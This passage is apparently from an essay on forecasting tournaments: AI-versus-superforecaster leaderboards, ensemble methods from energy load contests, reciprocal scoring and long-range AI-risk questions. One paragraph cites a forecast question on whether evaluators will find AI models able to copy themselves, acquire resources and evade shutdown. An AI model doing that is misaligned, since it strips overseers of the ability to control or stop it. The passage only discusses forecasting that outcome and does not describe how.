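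One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* expected that, with enough attempts, some AI system would eventually pass the human mark by luck. Suppose 30 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has a 5% chance of ranking above them by luck. If their luck were independent, the chance that at least one does so would be 79%. Many systems use the same underlying models, so the real chance is lower.

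Dominus met this problem when testing 527 entries against the market price. Chance alone would have put about two entries significantly ahead of the market, and two were ahead, Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Dominus argues that both deserve separate treatment because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That holds for the superforecasters, whom the organisers chose as the human standard in 2024, before any results. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute named Cassi's system in July for ranking highly on largely the same data. Forecasts the system made after that announcement would be a fair test.

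The leaderboard changed a good deal in 2026. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary version, which covers only data questions, but Good Judgment noted that most had fallen back by April. On 6 July the superforecasters were still first overall, with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026). Lightning Rod sells forecasting models, and its own was fourth with 67.7. By mid-July, 17 entries had passed the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Luck is a less likely explanation for 17 entries than for four, although they all answered the same kinds of question.

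### Professionals and bots in FutureEval

In FutureEval, professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same week, which allows the direct comparison that ForecastBench lacks. To avoid rewarding luck, Metaculus selects the ten best bots on one set of questions and then compares them, as a team, with ten professionals on another set, which had 99 questions in spring 2026.

The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. Negative scores mean the professionals did better. The summer result comes from Wilson's report of 1 December.

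| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (p = 0.935) |

A score of −1.25 means that when the professionals gave the true outcome 80%, the bots typically gave it 79%. At −20, the bots would have given it about 65%. The intervals for the first four seasons overlap so much that a constant −15 would explain all four scores, even though the bots appear to fall further behind. The jump to spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The change from spring to summer could easily be chance.

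Unlike the ForecastBench intervals, the spring interval is narrow enough to support a claim of near parity. If the organisers had decided beforehand to count differences of up to five points either way as equal, the whole interval would have fallen inside that range. Its lower end corresponds to the bots giving 76% where the professionals gave 80%. Correlated questions would widen the interval, but FutureEval's subjects range from elections to petrol prices, so the correlation is probably small.

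The ranking of individuals is much less certain. Professionals took nine of the top ten individual places in spring and six in summer. The ten best spring bots had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, with intervals about 8.5 points wide, so it is unclear which was best. Metaculus ranks bots by total score because two other bots had high averages after answering only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions.

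Even between teams, detecting a small lead takes many questions. Judging by the variation in spring, an average gap of 1.25 points would take about 800 shared questions, or eight seasons, to reach statistical significance at the usual threshold. A tournament on AI progress would need more because its questions are more closely linked, and few organisers could write that many good ones. They can still report whether AI systems and human experts score within a stated margin of each other, if they choose the margin before seeing the scores.

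## The winner compared with an average of entries

When scores can't separate the leading teams, an organiser who needs a single forecast can average their entries. But most ensembles in energy papers combine several models from a single team into one entry. Good results from these ensembles don't show that an average of every team's entry would beat the winner.

### Teams that combine their own models

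Most of the recent winners of energy contests combined models. The teams in first, third and fourth place in the 2021 load contest all did so, and Farrokhabadi and colleagues thought that no earlier forecasting competition had shown the dominance of combinations so clearly. All five ASHRAE winners that Miller and colleagues describe submitted ensembles. Combinations also did well in the M competitions, a series on business, economic and financial data that Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. *The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in the fourth contest were combinations, and *Forecasting* (2020) counts five combinations among the top six. These counts are weak evidence that combining models helps a team win, because plenty of losing teams combine models too.

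Comparing a combination with its own parts is more informative. *Quantile combination for the EEM20 wind power forecasting competition* (Browell, 2020) describes an entry in a 2020 contest on Swedish wind power that took a weighted average of the quantiles from two models, one built from decision trees and the other from smooth curves. The combination beat both models in all four regions, and the team finished second. *Machine learning methods for GEFCom2017 probabilistic load forecasting* (Smyl and Hua, 2019) describes an unweighted version that came third in the qualifying match. The team averaged the 10% quantiles of their tree-based models and neural networks, and did the same for every other quantile.

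SVK, the winner of HEFTcom, used a more elaborate method. The team trained a separate model on each of three weather forecasts, and each model gave nine quantiles. A regression then predicted each final quantile from all 27 model quantiles. Browell and colleagues point out that when a weather forecast failed to arrive, the team could also fill the gap with predictions from the other models.

Combining methods doesn't always help. In GEFCom2014, Stephen Haben and Georgios Giasemidis mixed the quantiles of two methods, weighting them by how far into the month each hour fell. According to *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression for GEFCom2014*, the mixture had the lowest average loss of all their methods in rounds 12 to 14, at 5.36 against 5.41 for the next best. In round 15, its loss was 9.55, against 7.84 for the basic method they had started with. Over all four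 rounds, its average loss was 6.41, against 6.09 for a temperature-based method that had been their worst before round 12.

Liu's thesis used GEFCom2014 data to test 13 ways of combining four closely related models. The best method, which chose the weights by regression, had an error about 9% lower than the best single model and 11% lower than a simple average. This implies that the simple average's error was about 2% higher than the best single model's.

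### Weights that follow recent errors

When new outcomes arrive every day, a team can keep changing the weights. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Ziel, 2022) describes how Florian Ziel did this in the 2021 contest. He fitted four types of model, from simple time-series methods to large regressions, on histories ranging from 28 days to about three years. Models with short histories adjust quickly to changes in people's habits, while long histories include data on load in a cold January. For 1 February 2021, he tested combinations of up to 40 models, and a combination of five worked best.

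The algorithm scores a model by whether giving it more weight would have improved the combined forecast. Suppose the combined forecast was 1,230 megawatts, model A forecast 1,150, model B forecast 1,240, and the load was 1,200. B was closer than A, but the combined forecast was too high, and more weight on A would have lowered it. A therefore gains 80 points of credit because it was 80 megawatts below the combined forecast, and B loses 10 because it was 10 above.

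Weights grow exponentially with accumulated credit. In a simplified version with a learning rate of 0.01, the 90-point gap makes A's weight *e*^0.9, or about 2.5, times B's, so two models that started with equal weights now have weights of 71% and 29%. Ziel's version sets the learning rate automatically, lowering it for models whose credit has swung widely. It also smooths the weights across the hours of the day, so a few odd results at 5 a.m. don't produce unusual weights for that hour alone.

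This explains why biased models can be worth keeping. On 1 February one of Ziel's five models tended to forecast too low and another too high, and he describes them as correcting the bias of the rest. Over the 30 days of the contest, the combination's error was 23.4% below the reference forecast's. That was about four percentage points better than his best single model, or roughly 5% less error. On the 60 days he had used to choose the models, the improvement was about 10%. Some shrinkage is normal, since he had picked the five models for how well they worked together on those days.

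The winners, Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude, adjusted the coefficients within each model as well as the mixture of models. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* presents their method as a compromise between simple time-series models, which adapt quickly but ignore influences such as temperature, and machine-learning models, which capture those influences but fail when behaviour changes. A state-space model treats a forecasting model's coefficients as hidden quantities that drift, and revises its estimates of them after each new outcome.

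Suppose a model trained before the pandemic forecasts 1,200 megawatts every day, and the load is now 1,080. The state-space version multiplies the forecast by a factor that starts at 1 and should be 0.9. If the factor moves 30% of the way towards each day's correct value, it reaches 0.917 after five days, and the error falls from 120 megawatts to 20. At 10% a day, the error would still be 71. But if the load dropped only for a one-day holiday, the next day's forecast would be 36 megawatts too low at the 30% rate and 12 too low at the 10% rate.

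The right speed depends on how much the coefficients drift and how noisy the loads are, and a state-space model requires estimates of both variances. The winners adopted a new algorithm that also adapts the variances. They developed their method by trial and error during the contest and published results only for the final version, so the gain from each change is unclear. Ziel adds that their decision trees and neural networks forecast poorly alone but stayed in the final mixture.

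A tournament on AI progress can't copy these methods yet. Ziel's procedure let the weights settle for 30 days and compared combinations over 60 more, so it used 2,160 hourly outcomes before making a forecast. The XPT had only 38 outcomes. Weights estimated from so few results would mostly reflect luck, so organisers should start with equal weights or a median. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, supports this choice even where data are plentiful, reporting that the simple average is surprisingly robust and that few more complicated schemes beat it.

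### Why an average can lose to its best member

An identity shows how much an average gains. Let *f*₁ to *fₙ* be the forecasts, *m* their average and *y* the outcome. Each error *fᵢ* − *y* is the sum of (*fᵢ* − *m*) and (*m* − *y*). When we square these sums and average them over the forecasters, the cross terms cancel, because the deviations from an average add up to zero. That leaves

(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*fᵢ* − *y*)² − average of (*fᵢ* − *m*)².

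The squared error of the average forecast equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. The average forecast's squared error therefore never exceeds the individual mean, and the gap is largest when the forecasters disagree most.

Suppose three people forecast the best score on an AI benchmark as 40, 50 and 60. Their average is 50, and their spread, the mean squared distance from that average, is 66.7. The average forecast's squared error equals the mean of the individual squared errors minus the spread. If the outcome is 52, the individual squared errors are 144, 4 and 64, with a mean of 70.7, so the average forecast's squared error is 4. If the outcome is 85, the individual squared errors are 2,025, 1,225 and 625, with a mean of 1,291.7, so the average forecast's squared error is 1,225. Averaging reduces the error by 66.7 in both cases, but this hardly matters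 in the second because all three forecasts were too low. The person who forecast 60 has a squared error of 625, about half that of the average forecast.

With absolute error or pinball loss, averaging the forecasts of a quantile improves on the entrants' average loss only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. If they all fall on the same side of the outcome, the loss of their average equals their average loss.

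Adding forecasters to an average does not remove the errors they share. Suppose each forecaster is unbiased with an expected squared error of 100, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.6. The average of ten forecasts then has an expected squared error of 64, and the average of a thousand has 60.04. Energy teams' errors are correlated because they use many of the same weather forecasts. No HEFTcom team predicted the Hornsea 1 shutdown of 23 March 2024, so any average of the entries would also have been too high.

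Whether an average beats its best member also depends on how much worse the others are. If two unbiased forecasters make unrelated errors, their average beats the better one as long as the worse one's squared error is less than three times as large. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the limit falls to about 1.23 times. Averages do well when the forecasters are similarly accurate and the leader keeps changing. *Forecast combinations* cites a similar conclusion by the economist Allan Timmermann, that the success of simple averaging depends heavily on the ratio of the forecasters' error variances and on how unstable their models are.

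### Published comparisons with the winner

The best published comparison of a winner with an average of entries comes from the sixth M competition, which ran from March 2022 to early 2023. Teams forecast 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds over twelve four-week periods. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would rank in each fifth of the hundred. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) report in *The M6 forecasting competition* that the average forecast of the best 5%, 10% or 15% of teams was more accurate than the best team's.

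However, the organisers chose which teams to average by their final scores, and nobody could have known in March 2022 which seven or so teams would make up the top 5%. When the organisers ranked teams by a combined result for forecasting and investing, an average of up to the top 40% roughly matched the best forecaster, but that ranking was also possible only in hindsight.

The organisers also averaged the forecasts of all 138 teams whose forecasts differed from the reference forecast, and this average beat the reference. Only 38 teams did so individually, so the average was better than at least 100 of the 138 teams. An organiser could have published it every four weeks while the contest was running, because calculating it did not require knowing which teams would do best.

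Energy organisers don't seem to have published such a comparison. Browell and colleagues report every HEFTcom team's score but not the score of an average. They did release all the submissions, the outcomes and their code, so anybody can calculate it by averaging the teams' forecasts for each half-hour, one quantile at a time from 10% to 90%, and scoring the nine averages with the pinball loss.

Averaging the teams' quantiles can't produce a higher loss than the average of their losses, so the published scores limit how badly an averaged forecast could have done. For HEFTcom's top five entrants, the average loss is 24.1 megawatt-hours, and averaging their forecasts would have to reduce it by 8% to beat SVK's 22.18. That is possible, given that Ziel gained 5% to 10% by combining his own models. For all 24 teams in the final ranking, the average loss is 33.9, and the reduction would have to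 be about a third. A simple average of all 24 would probably do worse than SVK because of the weak teams, though a median might do much better.

### Choosing the winner before the test

Comparing the average with the final winner is unfair to the average. The winner is the best of dozens of entrants, partly through luck, and nobody could have known at the start to follow its forecasts. GEFCom2014 shows how large the advantage of hindsight can be. The team that won the load track improved on the reference forecast by a weighted average of 50.8%. An imaginary entrant made up of the best submission in each round would have improved on it by 54.2%. Haben and Giasemidis scored 48.5% in the contest. They calculated that their mixture would have scored 51.4%, ahead of the winner, but warned that its weights were fitted to the same rounds.

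The fair test is to choose the winner from the first half of the contest and then score that entrant and the average on the second half. The table gives an example with invented losses.

| Entry | First half | Second half | Whole contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 20 | 26 | 23 |
| Team B | 22 | 23 | 22.5 |
| Team C | 24 | 22 | 23 |
| Team D | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Average of the four entries | 22 | 23.5 | 22.75 |

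Team B beat the average over the whole contest, but an organiser who had to choose a forecaster at half-time would have chosen Team A, whose second-half loss was 26, compared with 23.5 for the average. We can define a winner-to-ensemble measure as the fraction by which the average reduces the chosen winner's second-half loss, which here is 1 − 23.5/26, or about 10%. A negative value would mean that the early winner did better than the average in the second half.

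HEFTcom is a good contest on which to try this. SVK took the lead early and kept it, so an organiser choosing after the first month would have picked SVK, although BridgeForCast did better over the remaining two months. We don't know whether an average would also have beaten SVK over those months, and it may well not have, because SVK had a clear lead.

Splitting the questions only once wastes data and can give a misleading answer by chance. It is better to pick the leader after every round, score that leader and the average of entries on the next round, and add up each one's losses. Organisers should split the questions by date, not at random. In a random split, a single breakthrough can affect questions in both halves, so a forecaster who was lucky about it in one half will be lucky in the other, and that luck will look like skill.

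Organizers also have to set the rule for the average in advance, including how to treat missing and faulty entries. Because weak teams tended to leave HEFTcom, an average of each day's entries might have improved over time without any team forecasting better. One faulty entry can also ruin a mean. ProbProfit's mistaken 40% quantile was so large that the mean of 60 teams' entries would still have been off by trillions of megawatt-hours, while the median would hardly have changed.

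### Averaging quantiles or averaging probabilities

There are two common ways to average forecasts that give a range of possible outcomes. Energy teams mostly average quantiles, as Smyl and Hua did. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) designs a market where an operator buys forecasts from many sellers and averages their quantiles, using weights that add up to one and change as results arrive. The other way is to average probabilities. For every possible value, the organiser averages the forecasters' probabilities that the outcome will be at most that value, then reads the quantiles off the combined curve.

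Suppose Forecaster A expects a score of about 40 on an AI benchmark and Forecaster B expects about 80. Each gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.

| Forecast | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 33.6 | 40 | 46.4 |
| Forecaster B | 73.6 | 80 | 86.4 |
| Average of quantiles | 53.6 | 60 | 66.4 |
| Average of probabilities | 35.8 | 60 | 84.2 |

Averaging the quantiles gives a narrow forecast around 60, a score that both forecasters consider almost impossible. Averaging the probabilities preserves their disagreement, with half the probability near 40 and half near 80. If the outcome is 82, the pinball loss on the 90% quantile is 14.0 for the averaged quantiles and 0.2 for the averaged probabilities. If the outcome is 60, the averaged quantiles have the lower loss, 0.6 against 2.4.

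The choice between averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities matters much less in load forecasting, because good teams rarely disagree by more than their own uncertainty. If two teams expect 1,190 and 1,210 megawatts, each with a standard deviation of 30, the combined standard deviation is 30 when we average quantiles and 31.6 when we average probabilities. In the AI example, the corresponding standard deviations are 5 and 20.6.

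Averaging forecasters' quantiles never gives a wider forecast, as measured by standard deviation, than averaging their probabilities. This helps when each forecaster is calibrated or too cautious, because averaging their probabilities then gives too wide a range, but it hurts when they are overconfident. Makridakis and colleagues found that even the 38 teams that beat the reference forecast were overconfident. Outcomes they gave more than about a 30% chance happened less often than they forecast. Averaging probabilities pulls such extreme figures towards the middle, which probably helped the average in that contest.

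Researchers have studied whether to average probabilities or quantiles since at least 2013, when Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler published a paper on the question, which *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (2026) cites. For AI progress, where people disagree mainly about speed, averaging probabilities seems the safer default. A policymaker who saw only the averaged quantiles in the example would think that experts agreed on 60. The drawback of averaging probabilities is that panellists usually give five or six quantiles, so the organisers have to assume a shape for the rest of each curve, especially beyond the highest quantile. The organisers can score both averages to find out which works better for their panel.

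### Averaging in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a report on the accuracy of forecasts for the XPT's 38 resolved questions. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. That gain was more than five times the largest gap between groups of participants, so combining forecasts mattered much more than which group made them.

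Even so, the median didn't beat a simple extrapolation of the trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change. Individual forecasters beat neither. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules predict both well.

Experts and superforecasters were similarly accurate overall, but their accuracy differed by subject. On MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the experts assigned two to three and a half times as much probability to the actual results as the superforecasters did. On climate technology, the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Carbon dioxide capture from the air reached 0.01 million tonnes a year, compared with medians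 of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Anyone wanting to use the better group's forecasts would have needed to know which group was better on each subject.

Averaging the two groups' forecasts wouldn't have fixed either kind of mistake. The midpoint of their hydrogen forecasts is $4.00, which is further from the truth than the superforecasters' figure. Both groups were too optimistic about how quickly the technology would become cheap, so their errors were in the same direction.

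The same arithmetic applies to the AI questions. Suppose three superforecasters gave the MATH result 5%, 9% and 14%, which average 9.3%, the real group's figure. Their Brier scores would be 0.903, 0.828 and 0.740, with a mean of 0.823. The variance of their forecasts is only 0.001, so the Brier score of their average would be 0.822. Averaging could barely reduce an error that everybody made, though it helped a great deal on the questions where people's mistakes differed.

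Organisers can reduce shared errors only by adding forecasts that are wrong in different ways. In HEFTcom, the team Rnt used its own AI weather models instead of the decision trees its rivals favoured, so its forecasts are the kind worth including in an average. In an AI tournament, the organisers could add a forecast from a fitted trend to the panel's average. If a trend forecast of 90 joins forecasts of 40, 50 and 60, the average rises from 50 to 60. When the outcome is 85, the average's squared error falls from 1,225 to 625, but when the outcome is 52, it rises from 4 to 64. The trend is worth adding if outcomes far above the panel's forecasts are common enough, and the XPT's results suggest that they were common enough in AI.

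### One AI system against a crowd

The gain from combining forecasts also affects comparisons between people and AI. ForecastBench's human standard is the median of the superforecasters' forecasts on each question. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced a ForecastBench update on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that comparing a single model with this median was unfair, and suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

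The objection is sound if the question is whether an AI system forecasts better than a person. In the XPT, the median was about one standard deviation better than an individual, so a model could be more accurate than most superforecasters and still be less accurate than their median. But an organisation deciding whether to replace a panel of superforecasters with one AI system wants to compare the system with the panel. ForecastBench's organisers have the individual forecasts, so they could publish both comparisons.

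*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the "median public forecaster" fell from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd by October 2025. This entry is the median of many people's forecasts on each question, not one person of average ability, as the name suggests. The models that overtook it had beaten a crowd's combined forecast, which is harder than beating a typical member of the crowd.

The contest at the top of the leaderboard is less lopsided than the objection implies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system, the best in July 2026, uses an ensemble of models to generate forecasts and another model to review their reasoning and set a final probability, which makes it more like a panel with a chairman than a single forecaster. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which human teams that worked together consistently outperformed individuals, but ForecastBench's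 superforecasters mostly lacked that advantage. FutureEval avoids most of these difficulties by comparing one team with another.

Averaging forecasts may help less with AI models than with people. Many AI systems use the same few underlying models and find the same news articles, so their errors are likely to be highly correlated. The correlation can be extreme when models share inputs. Good Judgment notes that when ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Averaging ten models that behaved this way would give little more than the market price.

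## Risk questions that resolve late or never

Organisers can check whether an average of forecasts beats the best entrant because they eventually learn the outcomes, which in load forecasting come every hour. A question on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 may stay open for 74 years. A prize is a weak incentive over that time, and it can't reward a correct forecast of human extinction at all. At 5% interest, $1,000 payable in 2100 was worth about $22 in 2022, when the XPT asked for forecasts to that date.

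### Long-range load forecasts

Electricity planners have a milder version of this problem. Power stations take years to build and run for decades, so planners need load forecasts 10 or 20 years ahead. No energy competition seems to have scored forecasts that far ahead. Forecasts in GEFCom2017 reached only about two months past the deadline.

Planners usually write scenarios, such as high, medium and low economic growth, and forecast the load in each. Years later they can put the actual growth and weather into the old model. If it gives roughly the right load, they understood what drives demand but misjudged the economy.

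Checking old forecasts can reveal large errors. American electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year for decades before the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities had planned for that growth to continue. It then fell to less than half that rate. Over ten years, 7% growth nearly doubles demand, while 3% growth raises it by about a third.

Still, a planner in that position could see within two or three years that demand was falling short of the forecast. But two people who put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 3% and 0.4% will observe the same thing in 2029, unless extinction has already happened.

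### How little small probabilities reveal

Even questions that resolve quickly reveal little when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. The expected loss in Brier score from this tenfold exaggeration is (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. The expected loss in logarithmic score is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0067.

By comparison, someone who says 60% when the true chance is 70% loses 0.01 in Brier score, as much as they would lose by making the tenfold exaggeration on 123 questions. Under the logarithmic score, they lose as much as they would by making it on about three. Organisers who care about small risks should therefore prefer the logarithmic score, but neither score helps much without many questions.

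Suppose Nora gives 1% to each of a hundred independent events, and Ben gives each 0.1%. The chance that none of them happens is 37% if Nora is right and 90% if Ben is right. Seeing no events would therefore be only about 2.5 times as likely if Ben is right. It would take about 330 such questions without an event for the ratio to reach 20.

Nobody can ask 330 independent questions about AI catastrophes. Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 as 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among AI experts. The experts' figure is 200 times higher, but if humanity survives to 2030, their logarithmic score will be worse by only 0.0002. For extinction by 2100, the medians are 0.38% and 3%, so survival is only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' median as under the experts'.

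It is also unclear whether people can express such small probabilities reliably. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which members of the public gave estimates of existential risk 750,000 times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, than when they answered in percentages.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee argued that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates a thousandfold. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, conceded the general point in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters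 and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), saying that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

### Rewards for predicting other forecasters

The XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030, rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters would say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version, in which organisers split skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median, and the prize shrinks with the square of the prediction's error. If you expect the other group to work hard and report honestly, your best guess at their median is your own best estimate of the truth.

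In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three agree. If all three write the same number, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. To rule out the lazy answers, the researchers assume that Anna always works hard, that the others know somebody does, and that everyone who works hard expects the others to reach the same answer.

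That last assumption fails for AI risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the XPT did not materially change either side's views. Under the basic version, an expert who believes the risk is 10% but knows that the other group's median is near 0.4% does best by writing 0.4%. The researchers' remedy is to recruit people with strong forecasting records, so that nobody expects the others to be biased. But the expert then has to accept that a good record on elections and oil prices is evidence of skill at forecasting AI risk, and the two sides disagree about that.

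Private information causes a similar problem. Forecasters who have read an obscure article score better by ignoring it if the other group probably hasn't read it. The 2021 paper suggests using large teams that share what they find: if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Large teams don't help when an AI company's employee has seen an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company can find it. Forecasters may also be lazy or collude with friends in other groups. Organisers can reduce both risks by keeping the teams anonymous and requiring written reasoning.

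The researchers tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, giving five quantiles for each. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups and told one that the most accurate would win $100, another that the closest to a panel of superforecasters would win it, and the third that a draw would decide. On an error scale where lower is better, the typical participant scored −0.53 with the accuracy prize, −0.52 with the reciprocal prize and −0.34 with the draw. The gap between the accuracy and reciprocal prizes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). On a measure that used all five quantiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than the accuracy prize, at −0.51 against −0.61 (p = 0.03).

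This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but weak evidence about how well it would work for forecasts about 2100. The outcomes in the study were less than four weeks away and its superforecasters were themselves competing for accuracy prizes, so guessing their answers was almost the same task as guessing the outcome. Forecasters on a panel about 2100 won't see the outcome in time to be paid for accuracy.

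In the XPT's version, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted those of experts and superforecasters. They had no reason to misreport their own forecast, but no reward for its accuracy either. The organisers then compared the participants who best predicted others' forecasts with the remaining participants. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, with the number of forecasters in brackets. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

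| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% (88) | 0.38% (88) |
| Superforecasters, top fifth at predicting others | 1.82% (16) | 0.088% (16) |
| All AI experts | 12% (30) | 3% (29) |
| AI experts, top fifth at predicting others | 3% (5) | 0.24% (5) |

If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate, these results are a reason to trust the lower estimates. Hadshar considers this link plausible but unproven, and notes that superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. The top fifth of experts contains only five people.

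The pattern could also arise without any difference in judgment. Suppose 70 of 100 people think a risk is 1%, 30 think it is 10%, and each assumes most others agree with them. The median is 1%, so the 70 predict the median correctly and the 30 don't, whichever group is right about the risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it.

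### Questions that a panel will decide

LEAP has used a related method for outcomes that nobody can measure. It asks whether more than half of its panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance and expects it in 2050 if it happens. The XPT has a similar question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that such AI exists.

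These questions can resolve, but the answers are easy to misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events.

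A forecast of the panel's verdict differs from a forecast of the event whenever the panel might be wrong. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to declare it mistakenly 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her forecast that the panel will declare rapid progress should then be 36%. The share of votes for "rapid" differs from both forecasts, because 23% of panellists could choose "rapid" in a future where most people agree that progress was slow.

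The institute corrected its wording but defended the question because, it said, it can score the answers in 2030 and the panel's collective judgment is more trustworthy than any one expert's. titotal recommended also asking for the plain probability, which would take panellists little effort and would show readers what the experts actually believe.

### Nearer indicators

Organisers can also ask about events in the next few years that might foreshadow a catastrophe. Such a question helps only if its answer would change people's estimate of the final risk. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

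Participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their views the most. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the groups started about 25 percentage points apart and expected the best single question to narrow that gap by only about one point.

One of the better questions was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said that a yes would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%, but they gave a yes only a 1% chance. Let *R* be the catastrophe and *I* the indicator. A consistent forecaster's estimates satisfy

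P(*R*) = P(*I*) × P(*R* given *I*) + P(not *I*) × P(*R* given not *I*).

With the sceptics' figures, a no, which they consider almost certain, would lower their estimate only from 0.1% to 0.091%. Organisers can use the same equation to check entries, by asking for all four probabilities and querying any set that doesn't satisfy it.

Capability questions may be especially poor at separating the sceptics from the concerned group. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a set of very bad AI outcomes over the next thousand years at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%, so much of their disagreement is about when the danger arrives.

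Organisers can also ask about smaller harms of the same kind. In the ninth LEAP survey, held in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, which implies about a 16% to 18% chance of one by then. Organisers can score probabilities of that size far more usefully than 0.02%.

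It is less clear that the answer would help us judge the risk of a global catastrophe. In the XPT, superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 0.73% chance, while experts gave it 5%. In LEAP, superforecasters thought the smaller harm was slightly more likely than experts did. The two panels differ and answered four years apart, but if the pattern holds, a disaster that killed 50 people would be little evidence of which group was right about a global catastrophe.

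### Questions with conditions

Organisers can also ask forecasters to estimate a risk under stated conditions, as electricity planners forecast load for each scenario. LEAP described a slow scenario, in which AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI directly causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

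| By the end of | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

At most one of these columns can ever be scored against events. The planners' method of putting actual growth into an old model won't work here, because the experts gave numbers, not a model that can be rerun.

The gap between the columns isn't necessarily caused by faster progress either. The 2021 paper on reciprocal scoring uses face masks to explain the problem. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still predict more deaths if the government requires them than if it doesn't, because governments tend to require masks when a pandemic is severe. Similarly, governments are most likely to restrict AI after a frightening incident, so forecasts could wrongly suggest that restrictions increase the risk.

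The paper's solution is to ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately and nothing else changed, and to compare the answer with an unconditional forecast. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters did this for 13 COVID-19 policies or packages of policies. Nobody can observe the same country both with and without a policy, so the organisers had to use reciprocal scoring again.

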